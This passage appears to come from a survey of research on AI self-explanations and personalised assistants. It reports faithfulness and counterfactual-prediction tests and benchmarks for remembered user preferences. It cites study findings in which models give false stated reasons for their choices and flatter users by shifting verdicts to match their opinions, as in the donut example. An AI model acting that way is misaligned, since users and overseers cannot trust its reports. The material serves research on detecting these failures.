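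A model can also repeat the same false reason every time, so a stronger test is whether the stated reason correctly predicts the model's answer in a new case. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. GPT-4 said yes, because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. By the same reasoning, pork belly should be hard to find there too, but GPT-4 said it wasn't.

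*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more troubling example. In it, GPT-5.2 faced a dilemma in which a car kills four men if it continues straight and four women if it swerves. The model chose to continue, citing the principle of "not taking active measures" when the numbers are equal. When the genders were swapped, it chose to swerve into the men. The stated principle explains only the first choice, but a preference for sparing women would explain both.

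An explanation can be consistent and still false, as with the lamp that came first in the device list. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) describe a similar case in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, in which a prompt asked Qwen3-8B to pick two television shows from a list of 14 and write a short story about them. The model picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses and justified the choice in its chain of thought by saying the show had been a big hit. The show was first on the list, and when it came last, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses, though it was just as famous. A new list with the show still at the top wouldn't have exposed the false reason, so a test needs a new case that separates the stated reason from other possible causes.

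### Training models to be self-consistent

Developers usually train a language model on one input at a time and score each answer separately. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, argue that this misses failures that appear only across several answers. For example, each reply from a sycophantic model may seem reasonable, but the model gives different answers to users with different opinions.

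Their proposal scores related inputs together. For two inputs x₁ and x₂ with outputs y₁ and y₂, a consistency function φ(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂) is 0 if the outputs are compatible and −1 if they conflict. In one version, training then maximises

usual training score + λ × average of φ,

where λ sets how much consistency counts. If 3 out of 10 pairs conflict, the average of φ is −0.3, and with λ = 0.5 the model loses 0.15.

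Pres and colleagues distinguish "instance-level" comparisons, which are between a model's ordinary answers, from "meta-level" comparisons, which check a model's description of itself against its behaviour. A developer can apply a meta-level comparison to a chain of thought by changing the factor that the reasoning treated as decisive and checking whether the answer changes accordingly. For example, if the household assistant says it chooses the lamp nearest the armchair, the developer moves the armchair closer to another lamp and checks whether the assistant chooses that one instead.

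Training can fix a mismatch between an assistant's explanation and its behaviour by changing either one. If an assistant says it chose the nearest lamp but actually chose the first on its list, it could learn to give the real reason or learn to choose the nearest lamp. Either change would make the explanation true, but only the second would get the user a better lamp.

The main practical objection is that someone still has to specify which answers count as compatible. Pres and colleagues reply that recognising a contradiction is easier than writing a correct answer, and that language models can do it at scale. They concede that a model could satisfy the function by being vague, since "it depends on the room" rarely contradicts anything, so they want developers to keep rewarding helpful, specific answers as well. It is not yet known how much flexibility a model would lose. Pres and colleagues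 also cite experiments in which consistency training made sycophancy worse in purpose-built models.

Choosing the right relation is especially hard for a personal assistant. The function that penalises sycophancy requires the same answer whatever preference the user reveals, which suits a question of fact but not a choice such as how bright to make a reading lamp. A developer would have to decide in advance which facts about a user should change the answer, and deciding this is a large part of what makes an assistant adaptive.

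### Using an explanation to predict the next answer

Counterfactual simulatability is how much an explanation helps an observer predict what the model would do on a changed input. Doshi-Velez and Kim discussed the idea in 2017, and Chen and colleagues were the first to measure it for free-text explanations. Suppose a model answers that eagles can fly and gives the explanation that all birds can fly. A reader would then expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. If it answers that they can't, that answer is correct, but the explanation has misled the reader about the model's behaviour.

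Chen and colleagues had language models write ten new yes-or-no questions for each explanation. Human annotators then judged which answer the explanation implied, or whether it implied none. Two scores use only the questions with an implied answer:

precision = questions where the model gives the implied answer / questions with an implied answer

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of these questions.

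If an explanation implies answers to six of the ten questions and the model gives five of those answers, the explanation's precision is 5 / 6 = 83%. Generality is one minus the similarity between the questions an explanation applies to. One way to measure similarity is the share of content words that two questions have in common. "Can penguins fly?" and "Can ostriches fly?" share one of their three distinct content words, so their similarity is 0.33 and the generality of this pair is 0.67. An explanation about all birds should score higher on generality than one about eagles because it applies to more varied questions.

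GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 81.1% when it reasoned before answering and 83.9% when it explained its answer afterwards. For GPT-3.5, both figures were about 77%. As a check, Chen and colleagues made models justify answers they hadn't chosen, and precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the measure can detect a bad explanation. Precision and plausibility were almost uncorrelated (0.012). Different annotators' plausibility ratings correlated at 0.388, so noisy ratings alone don't explain the result. Training a model to write explanations that people like may therefore do little to improve precision.

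Precision also depends on what the observer knows. The explanation "omnivores can use chopsticks" implies that pigs can use them only if pigs are omnivores. A model that doesn't class pigs as omnivores could answer "no" for pigs and still be consistent with its explanation. Chen and colleagues told annotators to fill gaps in the explanation with their own knowledge, so some mismatches may be disagreements about facts.

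A precision of about 80% also doesn't show how much the explanation contributed. Random guessing would get half of these questions right, and someone who saw only the model's first answer might do better.

### The gain from an explanation

To isolate the contribution of the explanation, Mayne and colleagues had observers predict the same answers with and without it. They divide the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

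normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If an observer predicts 70 of 100 answers correctly without the explanation and 79 with it, the gain is 9 percentage points and the normalised gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 30%. An observer who starts at 90% needs to improve by only 3 points for the same normalised gain, so a few lucky predictions raise it more when starting accuracy is high. A negative normalised gain means the explanation made predictions worse.

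Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, up to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, both since superseded. They used 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets on topics such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. In a typical case, the model reads a short description of a patient, says whether the patient has heart disease and explains its answer. For most of the datasets, the second case in each pair is another real record that differs from the first in at most two features, such as age and cholesterol. This avoids medically absurd combinations and keeps the two cases similar enough for the explanation to apply to both. Five language models, some of them among the 18, served as observers.

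Explanations from all 18 models improved predictions of their behaviour, raising accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 points, or normalised gains of 11.0% to 36.5%. Averaged across models, the normalised gain was 42.8% for diabetes but only 6.0% for moral dilemmas. Predictions cannot be perfect because models sometimes answer the same question differently. For Qwen3-32B, an observer who always knew its most likely answer would have achieved a normalised gain of 77.8%, compared with 35.6% using its explanations, so randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall from a perfect score.

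Some explanations were harmful, though this isn't visible in the averages. In the ten models for which Mayne and colleagues give figures, between 5.8% and 15.1% of explanations left all five observers with the wrong prediction. In the income task, this happened more often when the changed case differed in education level or occupation. Differences in sex, race or age had little effect, so the harmful explanations didn't seem to mask social bias in particular.

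Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. Models' own explanations produced normalised gains of 30.2% to 35.9%, depending on the family, and the replacements produced 28.0% to 33.2%. Mayne and colleagues interpret the difference as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that other models lack. However, the replacements produced about nine tenths of the gain, so most of it seems to come from a sensible account of how any model might judge the case.

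### Behaviour found in real conversations

Karvonen and colleagues study behaviour that no researcher planted. Their system, CHIVE, takes prompts mostly from real conversations with chatbots and collects 30 responses to each from the model under study. Another language model looks for unexpected behaviour in the responses. It then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, collects new responses to each version and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. A model judge then checks whether these experiments support a proposed cause of the behaviour.

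In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain animation code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. When CHIVE renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 responses. With the names "upper" and "lower", it appeared in about 57%. Removing the rest of the code made no real difference, and the error rate was still 73% when a comment explained what the parameters do. The names had apparently led Gemma to treat the parameters as a minimum and a maximum.

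Karvonen and colleagues turned these experiments into a prediction test. An observer reads the original conversation and a proposed edit, then estimates the probability that the edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. To keep the correct answers clear, they counted an edit as effective only if the measured change was at least 50 points, and as ineffective only if it was at most 15.

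They used the test to evaluate three tools that read a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. One tool answers questions about the activations, one describes them in words, and one breaks them down into labelled features. The score is the chance that the observer rates a random effective edit above a random ineffective one, so guessing would give 0.5. When Claude Opus 4.8 was the observer and Gemma was the model studied, the score was 0.814 without tools and 0.808 to 0.812 with them. GPT-5.5 gained nothing from the tools either, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 0.793 to 0.654 when it used the verbal descriptions.

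The tools' descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but they stated the causal connection for only three of 479 effective edits. In another case, Gemma had to supply the name of a channel on the streaming site Twitch and used "xqc", copied from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and the observer wrongly concluded that changing the default would have no effect.

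This null result covers observers that could read activations but not alter them. The same kinds of tools have helped in earlier tests where researchers had trained a hidden behaviour into a model, because a concept that appeared in the activations but not in the prompt could reveal the behaviour. In CHIVE's cases, the cause is already in the prompt, and the observer has to work out which part of the prompt mattered.

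### Learning to name a cause and learning when it matters

Karvonen and colleagues also trained two models on CHIVE's findings. One form of training taught a model to explain its behaviour in its own words, and another taught it to answer yes or no when asked whether a particular edit would change that behaviour.

On new CHIVE cases, written explanations from the untrained models didn't help observers. After training, the explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because they were specific, confident and often wrong.

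A test with planted opinions shows one way this training can fail. The models read a Reddit post along with a user's opinion, judged whether the post's writer had behaved badly, and then had to explain their verdicts. The opinion changed some of the verdicts, but the models would have reached the others without it.

| Who explains the verdict | Cites the opinion when it swayed the verdict | Cites the opinion when it made little difference |
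|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 1% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 84% | 82% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, untrained | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, trained | 61% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, as an outside reader | 100% | 100% |

When an opinion had swayed its verdict, Qwen3-8B cited that opinion 1% of the time before training and 84% after. A hint test's faithfulness rate would count only these cases. But the trained model also cited the opinion in 82% of the cases where the opinion had made little difference, so it had learned to mention opinions without learning when they mattered. The larger model partly learned to distinguish the two kinds of case.

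Yes-or-no training worked better. When asked whether removing the opinion would change its verdict, Qwen3-8B initially answered yes every time. After training, it answered yes in 82% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and in 9% of those where it hadn't. None of the training had targeted planted opinions, so what the model learned from varied edits carried over to this narrower task.

After training on the same data, Llama-3.1-8B predicted Qwen3-8B's behaviour as well as Qwen3-8B did, and vice versa, so the training revealed no special self-knowledge. Mayne and colleagues found a small advantage for self-explanation, but they compared explanations from models without this training. Both results may be correct, since training on thousands of examples could give one model whatever information another initially had about itself.

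### Why success with planted hints may not carry over

Hase and Potts trained models on questions containing a planted cue, such as a professor's opinion. After a model answers, an observer model reads its chain of thought and predicts what it would have answered without the cue. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to state the cue's influence and is then trained on the new version.

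In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat the last donut, which their husband had been saving, and says they think it wasn't. Before training, the model agreed with the user and gave reasons of its own. After training, it reasoned that it would normally call this unacceptable, but would "adjust my response to align with your perspective". The model is still sycophantic, but its reasoning now shows this to the reader. Hase and Potts didn't try to stop models from following cues.

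They scored the observer on planted cues with

√(share of influenced answers it detects × share of uninfluenced answers it clears).

An observer that attributed every answer to the cue would score 0, because it would not correctly identify any of the uninfluenced answers. Training raised this score by about 35 points. Hase and Potts also used general changes to the question, such as replacing "most" with "least" or asking about a different material. For these changes, training raised the observer's accuracy by only about 2 points.

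The two scores are on different scales, so their ratio means little. Even the 2 points overstate how much the explanations improved, because on two of the four datasets an observer who saw only the model's answers also improved, which means the answers themselves had become more predictable. On the other two, the reasoning's contribution rose by 0.9 and 1.5 points.

An explanation has much less to cover for a planted cue than for a general change. The cue is a single factor that a stock sentence about deferring to the professor can describe, while the effect of a general change could depend on anything the model knows about the subject. Hase and Potts also chose general changes where the observer would have answered differently from the model, which made the predictions harder. Skill at one task didn't transfer to the other, and it barely transferred to cues that argue against an option,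 such as a comment marking it as incorrect. The score for these cues rose from 53% to 57%, compared with a rise from 34% to 72% for cues that favour an option.

A similar difference between tasks probably explains much of the disagreement between the Mayne and CHIVE results. In Mayne's test, the description lists every factor that could matter, and the new case changes one or two of them. If a model's explanation cites chest pain and age, the observer knows which factors to check. CHIVE's conversations are long, and the cause of an error may be as obscure as the name of a variable. CHIVE also selects for unexpected behaviour, so a sensible account of how a model would normally respond is likely to be wrong.

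The strongest observers in CHIVE could already predict a lot from the conversation alone, which left less for an explanation to add. On this evidence, an assistant's explanations are more useful for routine decisions about known factors than for surprising mistakes, though surprising mistakes are often what make users ask for an explanation.

### When people make the predictions

Most of these observers were language models, and people may gain less from the same explanations. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Participants saw an initial question with GPT-4's answer and predicted its answer to a related question, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it.

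After participants saw an explanation, their prediction accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, and their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. They always made the prediction without an explanation first, so some of the extra confidence may have come from seeing a question twice. Still, people are unlikely to rely on an AI appropriately when their confidence rises much more than their accuracy.

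The result depended on how the researchers changed the question. When they added background facts to the original question, accuracy rose from 76% to 82%. For new questions written by GPT-3.5, it fell from 56% to 54%. A designer could therefore make explanations look more or less useful by choosing different follow-up questions.

Participants' written reasons suggest when explanations help. One explanation mentioned a programme that provides free or cheaper school lunches to eligible pupils, and a participant used the eligibility requirement to predict the answer to a follow-up about guaranteed lunches. Another explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, which led a participant to predict wrongly that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. The comparison seemed informative but didn't determine GPT-4's next answer.

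Hong and Roth gave similar tasks to two language models and found much larger gains, averaging about 31 points for the weaker model and 15 for the stronger. The models could decline to guess, so part of this gain may come from guessing more often once they had an explanation. On the questions that people also answered, a model judge's prediction matched the human one only about 60% of the time, so the gain Mayne found for five language models may not hold for people.

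### Summaries, advice and actions on a screen

Assistants mostly write text, and nobody can predict a whole paragraph word for word. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore splits each explanation into separate points and checks how many hold for a new output. Suppose a model's explanation is that its summary of a news story includes the key event, a statistic and a quotation. If a new story contains all three but the model's summary of it includes only the event and the quotation, the explanation's precision is 2/3, or 67%.

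With human annotators, GPT-4 Turbo's precision was 0.81 to 0.89 for news summaries and 0.51 to 0.59 for medical suggestions. Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that models explain skill-based tasks better than knowledge-based ones. A small detail can also change medical advice completely. A user with chest pain during exercise might be told to warm up longer, but if they mention a new high-caffeine supplement, they might be told to stop taking it.

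The scores make the comparison between the two tasks look clearer than it is, because the researchers told the model to explain its summaries in general terms and its medical advice in specific ones. A general explanation such as "Include the key event" is true of almost any competent summary, so it can score well without revealing anything about this particular model. The researchers did not test how well the model's behaviour could be predicted without the explanation, which would have exposed this problem. The medical scores are also less reliable, because the language model that split the explanations into points did so correctly only 57% of the time, compared with 96% for news.

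An assistant that operates a computer has to explain its actions as well as its answers. *Navigation Alone Is Not Enough* (Patapati, 2026) introduces NeXUI, a benchmark for agents that use web pages on behalf of blind and visually impaired people. It has 225 tasks, such as changing a setting or correcting an error in a form, across 16 interfaces. The agent must explain every step in language that suits someone who can't see the screen. In 43 of the tasks, it must also stop and ask before an important action. For example, it may fill in payment details but must not press the final button.

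NeXUI scores each explanation on whether it matches the action, refers to information on the page and connects the step to the user's goal. If the agent gives the result it expects in a structured format, the benchmark can compare this with the next recorded state of the page. An agent would lose credit for reporting that it had saved a form before the page showed any change. Gemini 3.5 Flash completed only 44% of the tasks, and its explanations scored poorly.

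These checks test whether an explanation fits the page, not whether it gives the agent's real reason. An agent that always presses the first relevant button but says it chose the safest one could still score well. Reordering the buttons would expose the false reason, but NeXUI can't currently do this because its tasks follow a fixed sequence of recorded pages.

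## Preference tests with constructed histories and simulated users

In most tests of preference alignment, researchers give the assistant a history that states or implies what a user likes, pose a new request to which that preference is relevant, and score how well the answer fits. For example, a user might tell the assistant in March that glare gives them headaches, then ask it in June to recommend a bedroom lamp. Because the researchers wrote or annotated the history, they know which preference the assistant should have found.

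*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) describes two earlier tests. LaMP (2024) gives a model a user's profile and tests whether its output suits that person. PrefEval (2025) tests whether a model follows preferences that users state or imply, using both free-form answers and multiple-choice questions. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) reproduces the instructions for PrefEval's model judge. An answer that conflicts with the preference counts as a violation if it never acknowledges the preference, but passes if it mentions the preference and explains the departure. A separate check covers whether the assistant restated the preference correctly. For example, an assistant would fail this check if it said "since you enjoy bright light" to a user who avoids bright light because of headaches.

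A single pass rate doesn't show where the assistant went wrong. The assistant may never have recorded that glare gives the user headaches, or it may have recommended a good lamp without tailoring the choice to the user. It may also avoid glare when the lamp is a gift for someone else, or after new glasses have cured the headaches. Newer benchmarks test for these failures separately.

### Finding preferences in past conversations

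Xiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AlpsBench*, started from 2,500 real conversations in WildChat, a public collection of exchanges between people and chatbots. A language model, DeepSeek-v3.2, extracted facts and preferences from each conversation as candidate memories, and human annotators checked and corrected them. Another model, GPT-5.2, wrote the new requests. The benchmark scores each stage of memory separately:

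| Stage | What the model must do | Measure | Best of seven models | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | List the user's facts and preferences | F1 | 0.67 (DeepSeek-v3.2) | 0.38 (Llama 4 Maverick) |
| Update | Revise the list after a new conversation | F1 | 0.78 (GPT-5.2) | 0.62 (GPT-4.1-mini) |
| Retrieval | Find the relevant memory among 1,000 others | Recall | 0.95 (DeepSeek-v3.2) | 0.53 (Llama 4 Maverick) |
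| Use | Follow an implied preference in a general request | Share that pass | 0.75 (Gemini 3 Flash) | 0.18 (Llama 4 Maverick) |

Even the annotators' own lists matched with an F1 of only 0.76 for extraction and 0.84 for updates, so the best models came within about 0.09 and 0.06 of human agreement. DeepSeek-v3.2 probably had an advantage in extraction because it both proposed the candidate memories and served as the judge. Its verdicts matched those of human experts in 73% of extraction cases, compared with 96% for retrieval.

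Implied preferences were harder for models to recover than stated ones, and a model that recovers many stated preferences can miss nearly all the implied ones. A user who says "I don't eat meat" states a preference directly, while one who keeps asking for lentil recipes only implies it. GPT-4.1-mini recovered 55% of direct memories but 0.3% of indirect ones, while DeepSeek-v3.2 recovered 54% and 47%. This comparison seems to use a stricter matching rule than the main results, since Qwen3-max recovered 62% of all memories in the main results but only 44% of direct and 36% of indirect ones here.

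Recording more doesn't solve the problem. Xiao and colleagues connected GPT-4.1-mini to several memory systems, which store notes about a user and look them up later. One system, EverMemOS, captured 93% of the verified memories, but only 5% of what it recorded matched one. At those rates, for a user with ten real preferences, it would write about 190 notes and capture about nine of the preferences.

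With the memory system EverMemOS, GPT-4.1-mini followed implied preferences in 79% of general requests, up from 50%. But every memory system made the model worse at separating the real user from a fictional character. For example, an assistant writing a CV for a middle-aged professional shouldn't include details of a student they once played in a role-play. GPT-4.1-mini passed 26% of such cases without a memory system and at most 22% with one. Llama 4 Maverick, the worst at following preferences, passed 73%. A model can pass these cases because it rarely uses the history at all, so a good score on them means little unless the model can also follow preferences.

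### A good answer and the right answer for one person

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reward models, which score replies during training, can identify which of two accurate and helpful answers suits the person who asked. It used 2,830 questions from LaMP-QA, a dataset that lists what each user wanted an answer to cover. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that addressed those points and another that avoided them. If someone with headaches asked about lamps, the first answer might discuss glare and the second might discuss energy use equally well.

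Human raters confirmed the difference. The suitable answers averaged at least 4.84 out of 5 in each subject area for covering the user's points, and the unsuitable ones at most 1.49. The gap was smaller for general quality (accuracy, relevance and helpfulness), where the suitable answers averaged 4.89 to 4.99 and the unsuitable ones 4.30 to 4.72.

Gemini 3 Flash, acting as a judge, scored highest. It picked the suitable answer for 75.94% of lifestyle questions, 75.51% of society questions and 72.36% of arts questions, where guessing would give 50%. By default, the models saw only the question and the two answers, with no information about who was asking, so these scores don't measure how well they adapt to a user.

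Ma and colleagues left out the user's profile because developers don't train standard reward models to use one and because adding raw profiles made the models' judgments worse. They attribute the better-than-chance scores to overlap between these users' preferences and most people's. The small difference in general quality may also have raised the scores, and Gemini may have had an advantage because it wrote both answers.

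On this benchmark, choosing answers by general quality gives the wrong one for the individual user about a quarter of the time, even in the best case. To measure adaptiveness, an evaluator could compare a model's accuracy when it is given the right profile, no profile and a stranger's profile. Five methods designed or adapted for personal preferences scored only 49% to 68%, but the dataset has one question per user, and some of these methods normally learn from several.

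### When a preference should not apply

A user's real preference is sometimes the wrong basis for an answer. Suppose a user who insists on single-origin coffee poured by hand asks which drink to buy at a market stall. The assistant should suggest a hand-poured coffee if the user's prepaid wristband has plenty of credit, but coffee from the self-serve urn if that is all the credit will cover.

Lu and colleagues built 1,227 pairs of situations like these, covering 45 preferences. Within each pair, the preference, the wording of the request and 15 other memories stay the same, and only the situation changes. A model that responds the same way to both situations will therefore get one wrong. The test gives the model the memories directly, whereas a deployed assistant has to select what to store.

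In the first version of the test, the model chooses from four replies. One follows the preference, one departs from it and says so, one departs from it without comment, and one answers an unrelated request. The main score is

selectivity = rate of following the preference when it fits − rate of following it when it doesn't.

Claude Opus 5 followed the preference in 76.4% of the situations where it fitted and 11.5% of those where it didn't, a selectivity of 64.9 points. An assistant that always or never follows preferences scores 0.

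In the second version, the model writes its own reply. A model judge decides whether the reply relies on the preference and whether it suits the situation. A pair succeeds only if the model uses the preference where it fits, sets it aside where it doesn't and completes the request both times. These are the results for four of the eight models:

| Model | Selectivity when choosing, in points | Successful pairs when choosing | Preference used in both situations when writing | Successful pairs when writing |
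|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64.9 | 66.4% | 88.7% | 9.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.6 | 57.9% | 71.0% | 17.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 56.0 | 57.9% | 75.1% | 18.3% |
| Grok 4.6 | 17.7 | 23.6% | 92.0% | 3.6% |

Claude Opus 5 picked the urn coffee when it was one of the four replies, but when it wrote its own answer, it told the same user to skip the urn and buy coffee at another shop later. The list included the option of setting the user's preference aside, so the model did not have to come up with it. Recognising a suitable answer was much easier than producing one, as it was with the multiple-choice questions about what a wearer of smart glasses wants.

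When Lu and colleagues removed the description of the situation, selectivity fell to about zero for the five models they tested, so the score depends on context. A classifier that saw only the preference and the request recommended using the preference in both situations for 99.4% of pairs. Looking up memories by topic therefore can't solve the task, because a coffee preference, for example, is on topic whether or not the user can afford to follow it. Telling GPT-6 Astra that a true preference may not apply raised its successful pairs from 17.9% to 26.8% when it wrote its own replies.

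The scores for written replies are strict, though. The judge's partial category, implicit reliance on a preference, counts in full towards the rate of using it in both situations. The results also exclude replies that cover both possibilities without choosing, such as "get the hand-poured coffee if you can afford it, otherwise use the urn", although some users would be happy with that answer. Excluding these replies and invalid outputs removed 6% to 18% of pairs, depending on the model. Two people agreed almost perfectly on when preferences applied in a sample of 200 pairs, but the situations in that sample had been revised, and the sample was separate from the set used to test the models.

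*BenchPreS* tests a related problem, in which the assistant writes to a third party and social or institutional norms may rule out the user's preferred style. For example, a user who enjoys jokes probably doesn't want one in a letter to the tax office. Models that followed preferences more strongly also misapplied them more often. A benchmark that measured only preference following would give those models higher scores despite these errors.

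### When a preference changes

In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) study what happens when a user replaces one preference with another. They call an error stale binding when the model finds the right variable, such as the meal preference, but returns an old value. For example, the model might still answer "gluten-free" after the user has switched from gluten-free meals to Mediterranean ones.

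In a simple version of the task, the text repeatedly assigns new values to one variable, and unrelated lines control its length. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, fell as the number of old values grew. It was nearly perfect on long texts without updates, so length alone doesn't explain the drop. Of its 333 errors, 331 were old values of the right variable.

Mentioning an old preference again can lead a model to treat it as current. In one dialogue, a user says that visual materials work best, later switches to reading, and then says that "visual" was an earlier choice and is no longer current. When asked for the user's latest learning style, Qwen answered "visual". In dialogues that repeated an old value close to the question, Qwen returned an old value 75.5% to 94.5% of the time. Some of those repeats could be read as a renewed preference. When the wording made clear that the preference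 was historical, the rate fell to 25.5%, which is still high.

Qwen still represented the new preference internally. Guo and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict the current value from the model's activations. On questions that Qwen had answered with an old value, the classifier gave the correct value an average probability of 84.8%. The failure seems to lie in attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier piece of text contributes to the next word.

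A simplified model shows how old values can win. Suppose the model copies each value with a probability proportional to e^(attention score). If the current value scores d higher than each of k old ones, its chance of selection is

e^d / (e^d + k).

With d = 1, the current value has a 73% chance against one old value, 40% against four and 25% against eight. The current value always has the highest score, but several old ones together can outweigh it. A user who changes their mind often would therefore be harder to serve. In several open-weight models, shifting attention towards the current value corrected most of these errors when the question asked for that value directly. Nearly all the answers that were already correct stayed correct.

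Larger models can handle more changes. With 256 old values in the text, GPT-4o returned an old value on 32 of 36 prompts even after reasoning briefly, while GPT-5 answered all 36 correctly. But newer models still struggled with logs of 2,048 warehouse or software operations that depended on one another. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the correct current state in 9 of 40 cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 18 of 40. Nine of Claude's answers hit the length limit. Both models got all 40 right when given the final state directly. The limit shown here is in following complicated updates to things like parcels, and keeping track of a user's new taste in music would be much simpler.

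Multiple-choice tests can understate how often a model errs by relying on outdated preferences. On another set of changing preferences, Qwen2.5-7B had similar accuracy whether it answered freely or chose from a list, but outdated preferences accounted for 82.1% of its errors in free answers and only 29.4% in multiple choice.

People don't always say when a preference has changed. Someone who has always wanted late dinner reservations might just mention having a newborn. Barlark's *Your Assistant Remembers Everything You Said and Believes None of What Happened Since* (2026), a satirical post written by a language model, describes a study of such changes with nine models and 27,720 items. By its account, the models were nearly perfect when users stated a change but only 2.2% to 13.3% accurate when an event implied it, compared with 93.3% for people. Presenting the exchange as ordinary conversation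 instead of an evaluation reportedly raised accuracy by 52 points. These figures are second-hand and come from satire, so they are a reason to look for the effect but not good evidence of its size.

Test designers can control how obvious a change in preference is. In *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), the assistant acts on the old preference, which has a consequence for the user. The user then blames the assistant's behaviour and states a new rule. This tests whether the assistant obeys a correction, but doesn't require the assistant to infer anything. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) grades each change by whether the user signals it openly, subtly or not at all. It also marks the period when the user hasn't yet stated the new preference but the assistant could already detect that acting on the old one is wrong. If the user gives no sign of the change,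 no assistant could detect it without asking.

A test also has to include enough preference changes to affect the score. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) examined 1,554 sustained patterns in how real users engaged with categories of content. In 77% of them, the user kept returning to the same category, and in 13% the interest faded. Engagement is an imperfect sign of preference, but if most preferences persist, an assistant that never updates its memory could still get a high average score. Evaluators should therefore report results separately for cases where preferences change.

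### Simulated users who rate repeated help

A list of correct answers is enough to score a single request, but it is less useful for proactive assistance, where the same suggestion may be welcome at noon and annoying ten minutes later. Some researchers therefore use simulated users who react to the assistant as it works.

Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, took 1,000 profiles from a dataset based on US census statistics and used GPT-4.1 to generate a week of activities for each. They trained a small assistant on about 100,000 examples of how these simulated users would want it to behave. In the evaluation, each simulated user then faced 100 moments when the assistant could speak or stay silent. Four measures score the results:

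| Measure | What it covers | How the score works |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction Quality Assessment | The user's ratings of a suggestion for timing, intrusiveness, value, relevance and respect for their control | Average of the five ratings, rescaled from 1–5 to 0–1 |
| Temporal Appropriateness Index | Whether the assistant spoke only when the user would accept an interruption | Share of moments where the decision was right |
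| Categorical Alignment Score | Whether the assistant knew which kinds of preference mattered, such as timing or tone | F1 between its list and the reference list |
| Preference Semantic Coherence | Whether the assistant understood what the user wanted | Cosine similarity between numerical representations of its summary and the reference description, where 1 is a perfect match |

In one example, a simulated environmental scientist is making final changes to a client presentation. The assistant interrupts with encouragement and offers to review the timing of the slides. The user rejects the interruption and gives ratings of 5, 2, 3, 2 and 4. These average 3.2, so the quality score is

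(3.2 − 1) / 4 = 0.55.

The timing score is 0, because the assistant spoke when the user didn't want it to.

If the ratings follow the order of the questionnaire, the simulated user gave the timing of the interruption a 5, the highest rating, even though it had just refused the interruption. The first 2 would be for intrusiveness, where a lower rating is better, so the evaluator has to reverse the scale. If that 2 is the raw answer, it should count as a 4, and the quality score would be 0.65.

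Overall, before training, the assistant averaged 0.80 for quality but made the right timing decision at only 14% of moments. The quality score counts only the suggestions an assistant makes, so staying silent when the user wanted help doesn't lower it. Xuan and colleagues treat quality as their main measure, but on its own it would have made the untrained assistant look quite good.

Training on the simulated population raised quality to 0.92 and timing to 0.82. The assistant was then adapted to each user by adjusting its activations in response to feedback. For activities it hadn't seen in training, this raised the timing score by 0.10 (95% confidence interval −0.004 to 0.204) and left quality essentially unchanged. Neither difference was statistically significant. Most of the measurable improvement therefore came from learning what users generally want rather than from adapting to each person.

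The scores also depended on which model simulated the users. The trained assistant scored 0.875 for timing and 0.923 for quality with GPT-4.1, 0.546 and 0.619 with Claude Sonnet 4, and 0.404 and 0.946 with Llama-3.1-70B. Xuan and colleagues therefore use simulated scores to compare methods, not to estimate how real users would rate the assistant. Measuring how closely simulated users resemble people requires separate tests.

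Thirty-four people also compared replies from the personalized assistant and an ordinary one in illustrated everyday scenes. Each person judged 10 pairs, and they chose the personalized reply in 62% of the comparisons. However, participants didn't know whose preferences the assistant had adapted to and chose the reply that seemed more appropriate in general, so the result doesn't show that the assistant had adapted to their own preferences.

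The same people then took part in a second study that did use their own feedback. Each had 10 interactions with an assistant that adapted, one that didn't, or one that adapted only every other time. Average ratings for trust, comfort and satisfaction were higher with the adaptive assistant than with the fixed one. Several people with the fixed assistant noticed that their ratings didn't seem to change anything. Xuan and colleagues present these differences as descriptive because each group had only about 11 people. The study also lasted a single session, so it can't show whether people would still like the assistant after a month.

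### When a preference crowds out relevance

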